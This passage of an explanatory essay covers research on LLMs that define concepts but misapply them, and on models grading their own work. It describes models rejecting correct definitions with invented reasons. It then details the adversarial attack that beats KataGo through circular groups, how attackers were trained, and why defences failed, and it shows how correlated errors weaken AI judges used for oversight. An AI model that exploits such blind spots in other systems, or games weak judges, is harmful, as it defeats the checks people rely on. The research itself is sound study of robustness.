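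Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating them and 0.40 for editing them. Classifying is a yes-or-no task in which random guessing gets half the answers wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. The models therefore misclassified 27.5% of the examples. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, the doubled figure estimates how often it guesses. The 0.40 rates for generating and editing mean that the models got 40% wrong. The researchers did not double these rates because random answers would almost never be right; a random poem, for example, has almost no chance of being a haiku.

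A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, and reprints the results with every figure halved. This recovers the plain error rate for classifying, but it understates the failure rate by half for generating and editing. For example, two of the seven models scored 1.00 on generating game-theory examples because they failed all of them, and halving would turn that into a failure rate of 50%.

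Error rates differed by subject, which suggests that the errors have several causes. DeepSeek's R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, misclassified about 9% of the game-theory examples but 41% of the examples of psychological bias. In game theory, the payoffs determine the correct answer. The bias examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each writer showed a given bias. R1 may have had a poor grasp of the biases, or its answers may have differed from the psychologists' on posts about which psychologists themselves disagree.

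The generating task has a different weakness, because a model could know the concept but fail the extra conditions. For example, one prompt asked for a game with a three-by-three grid of payoffs, no repeated numbers, and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing). GPT-4o failed 78% of the game-theory tasks, 25% of the literary ones and 18% of those about biases. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall figure of 0.40 is weak evidence about poetry.

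### A model as the judge of its own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a wrong but consistent version of it, or might apply the concept differently from one question to the next. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models each write five true and five false instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they showed each instance to the model that had written it and asked whether it fit the concept. A model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a rhyme between similar but not identical sounds) and then deny that they are one.

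The "incoherence score" is twice the share of cases in which a model's verdict on its own example contradicts what it had set out to write. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself in 32% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 0.03, or about 1.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself on 52% of its own game-theory examples, slightly more often than random guessing would.

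The table shows results for this test and the three tasks as plain percentages. The researchers did not give the three tasks to o1-mini or o3-mini.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Contradicted its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 |
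| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 1.5 |

A model's self-consistency was a poor predictor of its accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself far more often than most of the other models, but it made the fewest errors in generating and editing and nearly the fewest in classifying. R1 almost never contradicted itself and failed more than half of its edits. On the psychological biases, Llama 3.3 and R1 never rejected one of their own examples, but they disagreed with the psychologists on 31% and 41% of the posts, respectively.

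A faulty category would produce this pattern, since a model that treated 5-8-5 as the haiku form would approve every 5-8-5 poem it wrote. But a model with an adequate concept of catastrophizing could produce it too. When it writes its own example, it can choose a blatant one that is easy to recognise later. The Reddit posts are messier, so it could do worse on them.

GPT-4o's high score is less damning than it looks, because the model was right that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, and raising that objection while reviewing the poem would have improved it. Self-critique can use contradictions like this to find errors, as in the coherentist reply to epistemic circularity. But the score doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's objections were correct, because the test compares the model only with itself.

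### Is the lower bound a lower bound?

The paper's other automated test goes beyond the 32 concepts. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. If the answer is right, the model writes five new questions about the same concept, answers them, and grades its answers in separate queries. It also adds a subtle error to a copy of each answer and grades the copy. Every grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. Overall, 31% of the grades were unexpected, which gives a rate of 0.62 after doubling.

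Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. If the model rejects its own wrong answer, they argue, it misunderstood the concept when it answered. If it rejects a right answer, it misunderstood when it graded. And if it approves a wrong answer, the test misses a misunderstanding, so the true rate can only be higher.

One of their examples shows where the argument is weak. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents, but not grandparents, are second cousins. It then invented a related question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two people are third cousins, but rejected that answer when grading it.

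The answer was right. A father's grandfather and a mother's grandfather are both great-grandfathers. If the two great-grandfathers were brothers, their parents are great-great-grandparents of both people, which makes the two people third cousins. The critic was wrong, and a developer who let it revise the answer would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The critic may have lost count of the generations, as people often do, rather than misunderstood cousinhood. In the argument for a lower bound, any such slip counts as a misunderstanding. If the model had instead used a faulty rule that stopped one generation short, it would have answered "second cousins" and approved the answer, and the test would have recorded no error. The test can therefore miss the errors that matter most for self-critique while counting errors that have little to do with concepts.

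A critic may also reject answers out of habit. The grading prompt told models to accept an answer only if everything in it was correct, including the reasoning. A model that rejected every answer would be right about all the spoiled copies and wrong about all the good answers. Its rate would be 1 however well it understood the subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.86, and the combined figure cannot show how much of that came from a tendency to reject answers.

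Newer models have such a habit. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) gave five models definitions from an international standard for software terms, along with subtly damaged versions. One damaged definition of "hyperparameter", for example, no longer mentioned neural networks. Most of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught the damage but also rejected many correct definitions, sometimes with invented reasons. The researchers had expected models to recognise the correct definitions and miss the damage. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to accept definitions even after noting problems with them. Ejaz and colleagues attribute the rejections to a bias towards finding fault. If they are right, a rejection in the earlier test may show only how readily the model rejects things.

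A model might also fail to introduce a real error into a spoiled copy and then correctly approve it, which the test would count as a mistake. Since 0.62 could be too high or too low, it is better read as a rate of unexpected grades than as an upper or lower bound.

This also affects the paper's most striking contrast. o3-mini had the lowest incoherence score, 0.03, but its rate on the grading test was 0.66, higher than GPT-4o's 0.46. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* notes that reasoning models in general were more coherent without doing better on this test, and asks why. This may be partly because the tests set different tasks on different concepts. Recognising a short example takes one judgement, while grading a worked answer under a strict instruction offers many chances to find fault.

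Both of o3-mini's scores measure its disagreement with itself, without comparing its answers to outside labels, so they don't establish that it had a coherent but wrong understanding. They show that a model can agree with itself on one kind of task and not on another. R1 is better evidence that self-agreement does not establish correctness, because the researchers compared its answers on the same 32 concepts with labels from people and from programs that checked the game-theory answers.

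### Slips, context and the missing human baseline

The framework cannot represent slips. It treats a model's "interpretation" of a concept as a function, which gives the same string the same value every time, so a single error on a poem becomes part of the interpretation. Real models' answers vary between runs and contexts. GPT-4o evidently had a usable rule for "out" and "soft" but failed to apply it while filling a gap in a poem, so its error was a slip or a misapplication.

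Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether a longer keystone would solve the problem. Models that defined a concept correctly then answered ten questions about its use without error 19% of the time. When the models also had to classify four examples correctly first, the figure rose to 40%. If all the errors were slips spread evenly across concepts, four correct answers would not help predict the next ten. The rise therefore suggests that errors cluster in particular concepts, but most concepts had only about ten labelled examples, so some clustering would occur by chance.

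It is harder to say whether people would pass, since the researchers did not give the tasks to a comparison group. Instead, they offer selected errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. For instance, GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, then gave an impossible length for the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. (Any length between 5 and 9 would work.) Selected errors can show that some failures are strange, but not how the average person would score.

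The forum post makes this objection most forcefully. Students memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to use what they have learned, so a correct definition is not a keystone even for people, and the paper gives no way to prove that any set of questions is one. The objection is sound and weakens the claim that no human could produce these combinations of answers, but it has much less effect on the practical finding. A developer still learns little from a model's definition of a concept about whether the model will apply it correctly, even if the same is true of people. The post's author also doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time, although that range comes partly from the mistaken halving.

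The gap between knowing and applying also appears in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how often models recognised a character's state of mind with how often they used it to answer questions about the character's behaviour and to judge that behaviour. On the SimpleToM test, a Llama model recognised the state of mind in 99.4% of cases but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. Other models had gaps of at least 21 points. On OpenToM, another test, the gaps ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 points, so the size depends heavily on the questions. Interventions could recover part of the missing accuracy, and that part looks like misapplication, since the models already had what they needed.

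### Newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) comes closest to repeating the incoherence test on newer models. It covers ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 491 concepts from general, medical and financial questions. In each of 12 tests, a model produced something to fit a request and then, in a new query, was asked a question whose answer should match that request.

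Two of the tests closely follow the original. When the models wrote a valid example of a concept, they later accepted it as valid 94% of the time. When they wrote an invalid example, they later judged it invalid 83% of the time. On the 2025 paper's scale, those rates give incoherence scores of about 0.11 and 0.33, which average 0.22, the same as the overall score in 2025. The match is partly luck, because the concepts, the prompts and most of the models were different, but the results give no sign that the problem had gone away.

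The models behind these averages differ widely. GPT-5 would score 0.04 on valid examples and 0.09 on invalid ones, and the later GPT-5.2 would score 0.14 and 0.31. In 72% of cases, Mistral Large denied that its own invalid examples were invalid. GPT-4o, which was very incoherent in 2025, came close to perfect agreement on several tests of examples and their properties. Since it was nominally the same model, the choice of concepts and the wording of the questions must account for much of its earlier score.

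The models did worst at recognising incomplete reasoning. They had to give a correct answer, deliberately leave a necessary step out of the justification, and then say whether the justification was incomplete. They called it incomplete in only 46% of cases. In the rest, they either had not left out a necessary step or did not notice that one was missing, and the test cannot distinguish between these failures.

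Most of the contradictions recurred when Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated the same prompts, which suggests that most were not slips. They ran 200 of the tests five times each, and on average 92% of the runs gave the same result as the majority. For results in which the model contradicted itself, the average was 88%. The contradictions may still depend on the prompts' wording, which the repeats did not vary.

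They then tested whether the more self-consistent models were also safer, using 215 mistakes that clinicians had confirmed in medical conversations. In one, a patient with known heart disease mentioned chest tightness, and the model discussed anxiety before giving conditional advice about emergency care. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on medical exam questions. This is the "dilemma" in the paper's title, because developers value consistency in a model that has to review its own work.

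The finding is only suggestive. It holds across models, but this part of the study compared only about nine. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). Without the test of incomplete reasoning, the link across models was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24, against 0.036 with all the tests). In 10 of the 12 tests, the consistent reply was "yes", so a model that always said yes would have scored perfectly on them. A model inclined to approve whatever it reads would therefore look consistent, and it would also be a bad critic. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated consistency from a tendency to agree.

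### Training away the disagreement

Researchers had studied this kind of mismatch before anyone called it potemkin understanding. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) started from the idea of having a model answer a question and then asking it whether the answer is correct. *RankAlign* (2025) argued that this check is too narrow because it covers only answers the model produces, and that the model's generation and validation should agree across all candidate answers, including ones it would rarely write.

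That demand is too strong if taken literally. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, and a good validator accepts both, but no one would expect a model to write "oganesson" as often as "helium". Some of the apparent gap between generating and validating reflects how common a word is.

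Their correction compares how likely the model is to write a word when the prompt asks for a right answer with how likely it is to write the same word when the prompt asks for a wrong one. For an idealised, rational answerer, they prove that

odds that the validator says yes = (probability when asked for a right answer ÷ probability when asked for a wrong answer) × r

where r corrects for any difference in how readily the answerer picks that word in the two situations. They treat r as 1 in practice. Suppose a model writes "helium" 30% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.3% of the time when asked for something that is not one. For "oganesson" the figures are 0.03% and 0.0003%. Both ratios are 100, so a consistent validator should accept either word with odds of 100 to 1, even though the model writes one of them a thousand times as often. Real models are not rational answerers with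 one settled set of beliefs, as Rodriguez and colleagues grant, so the formula is only a guide.

They used it to train three models so that the corrected generating scores would rank answers in the same order as the validating scores. On tests of following instructions and writing code, the correlation between the two sets of scores rose by up to 27 percentage points more than with the best earlier method. The models also got better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, by up to 7.3 points, and did not get worse at validating.

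They chose tasks on which the models were better at validating than at generating, and added some labelled examples to the training. Under those conditions it makes sense to train the generator to agree with the validator. This should help with GPT-4o's poem, since the model's judgement of "out" and "soft" was better than its writing. But if the validator judged rhyme by spelling, the same training would teach the generator to prefer rhyming "cough" with "though". The model would then contradict itself less often, and a developer who measured only consistency would record an improvement.

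## A Go program that misjudges circular groups

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by training its initial judgments of a position to match the results of its own search. This method has made it far stronger than any human player, but for years it failed to correct a mistake in how the program judges circular groups of stones, which ordinary players can learn to exploit.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. A group that encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group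 that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Sometimes two groups without two eyes hem each other in, and the players race to fill each other's liberties. A player must count the liberties of both groups to judge who will win the race.

KataGo's neural network takes a position and mainly outputs probabilities for the plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A search then simulates the suggested moves, applies the network to the resulting positions, and revises the first estimate. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview, KataGo's creator describes the search as a way to find out whether a move really leads to something good or the network had misjudged it. The search is a form of self-critique that works very well in ordinary positions.

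KataGo trains by playing huge numbers of games against itself, with a search at every move. Its neural network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. A better network improves the search, which supplies better moves to learn from. By 2022 the network alone, with no search, played about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. With 4,096 "visits" per move, each of which adds roughly one position to the search, KataGo was much stronger than the best human.

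### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started with a random network and learned only from its games against fixed copies of KataGo. The researchers had it play weak early versions first and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

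The attacker's first trick was to get KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and then to end the game by passing too. This had little to do with judging groups. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the trick failed in all of the next 1,000 games. They then repeated the training against the corrected version, and the new attacker found a more serious weakness.

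This attacker builds a group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then closes in on the ring from outside. The ring will lose the race for liberties unless KataGo defends it in time, but KataGo plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

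| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The difference between the last two rows is only five games, so it could be chance. The fall from 97.3% is too large to be chance, so more search clearly helps. But ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, and KataGo still lost most of the games.

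The attacker is otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but people can use the method without either. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post, advises players to start filling the ring's liberties even if the race looks hopeless, because the program will usually respond with slack moves elsewhere.

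### Why looking ahead does not expose the error

The search evaluates future positions with the same network that misjudged the present one. If the ring is still on the board five moves later, the network overrates it there too, and the search misses the danger. The network also guides which moves the search examines, and because it underestimates the ring's need for defence, the search rarely examines moves that would defend it.

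The search applies the rules of Go without relying on the network. If it simulates a line of play through to the capture, it removes the captured stones from the simulated board. The network then evaluates a position without the ring and correctly rates it as disastrous. The search can therefore discover the error if it reaches the capture while there is still time to save the ring.

The capture may be many moves away. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with games from this research, describes a game in which a program trained in the same way as KataGo was doomed by move 283, but its ring stayed on the board until move 335. Looking that far ahead takes a lot of computation. If three moves were worth considering at every turn, a search of 4,096 positions could cover all sequences of up to seven moves, and a search of ten million could cover up to 14. Searching nearly 2,500 times as many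 positions would only double the distance. KataGo's real search is more selective and follows some lines much further, but it relies on the network to choose them.

### What the network gets wrong

In a discussion on LessWrong, David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered evidence that the program doesn't lose these games because it is bad at long races in general or because the attacker's strange play leads to unfamiliar positions. He edited positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself but the group inside remained surrounded, and in many of them the error disappeared. It also didn't matter whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the group inside.

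This is the test of changing one feature, and the result points to a faulty category. The network's rule for judging whether a group is safe works on lines and branches but fails on large loops. A slip would not depend so closely on the group's shape. A misleading conversation, which can cause errors in a language model, doesn't explain this error either, because it recurs whenever someone gives the network a position with such a loop.

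Wu also proposed a mechanism. KataGo's network is convolutional, so most of its layers combine information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, it may learn to relay subtotals from stone to stone. In a line of ten stones with one liberty each, the fourth stone receives a count of 3 from one side and 6 from the other, adds its own, and gets 10. If the line closes into a ring, the counts can keep circulating. After two laps the total is 20, although the ring still has ten liberties. If the group inside has 12 liberties, the network would wrongly judge that the ring is ahead in the race to capture.

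Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are common in the training games. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a relay that double-counts on rings would still be right nearly always. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate sets of numbers that the network computes across the board) differed sharply. A later version of KataGo, which had trained on circular positions, differed from the original at those channels in much the same way. This links the channels to the error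 but doesn't show what they compute, so it doesn't confirm Wu's relay.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says people are still not sure why networks make this mistake, and describes another rule that could fail on loops. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. But a group that forms a loop can live with two eyes that look false, because its stones also connect the other way around the loop. This shape, called a two-headed dragon, confuses people at first too. They usually understand it once somebody explains it, whereas KataGo has to learn it from examples.

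### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether KataGo or a similar program could learn to handle circular groups. They tried three defences and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developers had already begun the first of these. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions containing rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a KataGo network from May 2023 at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with a network from December 2023. After KataGo's developers added positions from the latest attacks, the researchers trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 network.

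For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which lets distant points on the board exchange information directly. If the problem came from relaying information from neighbour to neighbour, this should have helped.

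| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained circular attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Retrained circular attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained circular attack | 512 | 81% |
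| Nine rounds | Separately trained circular attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained circular attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences made KataGo or its relative harder to beat, but none was enough. The nine rounds of training came closest. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo had 512 visits per move, which is already superhuman, but almost none at 4,096. The training seems to have left errors that a moderate search could correct. But the last attacker of the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter of the computing power spent on the program it beat.

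All of the attackers in the nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, location and the arrangement of the stones inside. These differences are slight to a human player, who would find each version about as easy to defend against as the others. KataGo reliably beat the attackers it had trained against and then lost to the next variation. It had learned something closer to a list of dangerous rings than the general idea of a ring. Similarly, a model that judges rhymes by spelling might memorise that "cough" and "though" don't rhyme, then accept "bough" and "tough".

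The transformer's failure counts against the part of Wu's explanation that blames convolutional networks. This program played at a strong professional level and won two of three games against professionals, yet at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games against the original attacker, which had never trained against it. It also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, though they leave open that a much deeper transformer might do better. Their result does not rule out the other part of Wu's explanation, the shortage of examples.

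The "gift" attack in the table uses no ring. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on the three defences, KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when the repetition rule changes. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule because it hardly ever matters and the shape is usually harmless. This is another faulty category, but the damage appears within two or three moves, so a larger search can find it. How well KataGo's self-critique works thus depends partly on how soon the consequences of an error appear.

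### Why self-play did not reveal the flaw

Go has a clear winner, and the network trains on who won. The result provides an outside check on one of the network's judgements only if one of the players acts on the opposite judgement.

Suppose KataGo is playing itself and Black has a ring that White could capture. The same network chooses both sides' moves and rates the ring as safe, so White has little reason to attack it. The ring survives and Black wins, which adds a game to the training data that appears to confirm the network's mistake. If White had used a network with different errors, it might have attacked and captured the ring, and the game would have been a useful counterexample.

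After the transformer failed, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. They suggest that playing an opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration, so the program can settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings. Rings are also rare, which makes this worse. Wu reported that the network's predictions changed dramatically within two months after KataGo's training began to include rings on purpose, which suggests that ordinary self-play had supplied far too few.

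The program that Wang and colleagues trained avoided both problems. Its network started from random numbers, so it had not inherited KataGo's evaluation of rings. It learned from its own side of the games, so it was not trained to imitate KataGo. Because its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies, it could find moves that work only against an opponent that ignores the danger. It also didn't have to be good at Go. A strong player would normally avoid its odd opening moves, and nothing in self-play would have led KataGo to try them.

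Another Go program would have been a less useful critic. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo are separate programs that learned by similar methods, and they also badly misjudged the circular positions Wu gave them. Wang and colleagues' attacker beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5% without any training against them, and people have used circular attacks to beat several other leading programs. Such shared errors are called correlated errors, and they also occur between language models. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them.

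An opponent built to attack KataGo will probably find one or two of its flaws in judging rings and miss the rest. As KataGo's developer points out in the comment on *Beyond the Board*, an attacker has little incentive to look for a second weakness once it has found one that wins. The number of possible fights involving rings is also enormous, since each can differ in its eyes, its liberties and the groups around it. Finding the flaws is slow too, and in the nine rounds the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences.

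### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's public training continues, and its training site added strong new networks in March and April 2026. In the March interview with Go Magic, Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still considers the research problem unsolved. There are so many kinds of fight that he expects some combination of a large ring and unusual surroundings to defeat the network, however many examples it has trained on.

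Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, gives a similar account in an August 2026 interview with Lantz in *Go Lives*. Morse says the obvious circular attacks no longer work. A month earlier, Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, had won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, and according to Morse, the circular attack played no part in those wins. Morse believes KataGo has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand. The circular attack became famous partly because it is so easy to explain.

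Both accounts are encouraging about known attacks. But the networks of 2023 and 2024 could also beat the attackers they had trained against, and each lost to a new one. Somebody would have to train a new attacker against the 2026 networks to find out whether they have learned to recognize circular groups in general or only more specific examples.

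## Asking other models for a second opinion

Researchers found a flaw in the Go program KataGo by training an opponent from scratch. Other Go programs that had learned in similar ways shared the flaw. Developers of language models can face a similar problem when they pick a second model, called a judge model, to grade the first one's answers. Because the judge did not write the answer or see the earlier conversation, it can catch many slips and misapplied categories. But it can catch errors caused by a faulty category only if it sorts the affected cases by a different rule.

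### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Excluding correct answers matters because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. The data covered 349 models on a public leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face and 71 on Stanford's public leaderboard, Helm.

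On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they actually agreed 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Nearly every pair on Helm and every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance.

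Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. Coming from the same company had a small effect, 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where the researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation above average. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

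Shared wrong answers don't prove that two models share a faulty concept. Better models may rule out the implausible options, leaving one tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. But whatever the cause, a second model that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to approve it.

The researchers also simulated hiring, where an applicant rejected by one firm can get a second opinion from another. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms ranked real résumés with randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

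### How shared errors distort a judge's grades

In an invented example, a judge uses its own answers as the answer key and is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on everything else. If it chose the same wrong option as the judge on 12 of the 20 questions the judge missed, the judge gives it 72 marks instead of 60. A stronger model is right on 90 questions and wrong on ten that the judge also missed. If they share six wrong answers, the judge gives it 86 marks instead of 90, because it marks ten right answers wrong and six wrong answers right.

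Kim and colleagues found that each judge in the leaderboard data overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. A developer who used such a judge to track progress would underestimate how much a better new model improved on an old one.

Judges that grade written answers also favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

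κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracies would reach. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. Nine judges then graded written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

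### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of judges should help if their errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel gains, using a statistic called the effective sample size. Suppose each judge's errors have variance v and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average error of n judges then has variance

(v ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

while the average error of m independent judges has variance v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as steady as the panel:

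m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The nine judges count as nine votes if their average correlation, r, is 0, and as one vote if r is 1. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this figure above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The judges, from seven model families, decided whether one sentence made another true ("entailment"), made it false ("contradiction") or did neither ("neutral"). A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences. Kohli counted an error when a judge's label differed from the one most people chose, then averaged the correlations between the judges' errors. The effective votes therefore measure how independent the errors are and do not mean the panel is only as accurate as two judges. The table shows results for two sets of sentence pairs, MNLI and SNLI, and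 for AlphaNLI, where the task is to choose the more plausible of two explanations.

| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy (%) | Best single judge (%) | Prediction for nine independent judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |

Kohli summarises the estimate as 2.0 to 2.5 votes, or 2.0 to 2.4 in one passage. New wording and a higher temperature barely changed it. When the judges reasoned before answering, the estimate fell to 1.94, so reasoning made their errors more alike.

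Some correlation is unavoidable, because hard cases are hard for everyone. Ten human labels per item, sampled from the same data, amounted to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. To estimate the effect of difficulty, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation, although some items may be hard for models in particular.

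The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and the unanimous answer was wrong on 29 of them. Independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Where all nine erred, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", a label that people had preferred for only 16.5% of the items overall. A shared faulty category would produce this kind of clustering. The models may be treating some pairs as contradictions when they merely don't fit together well. They may also be following a stricter convention than the people did, in which case the "right" label is debatable.

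Models can also share errors in how they apply their categories. In a separate test where the judges chose the better of two replies, all nine leaned towards the one labelled A. Voting cannot cancel a bias that every judge has, but swapping the order of the replies can expose it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

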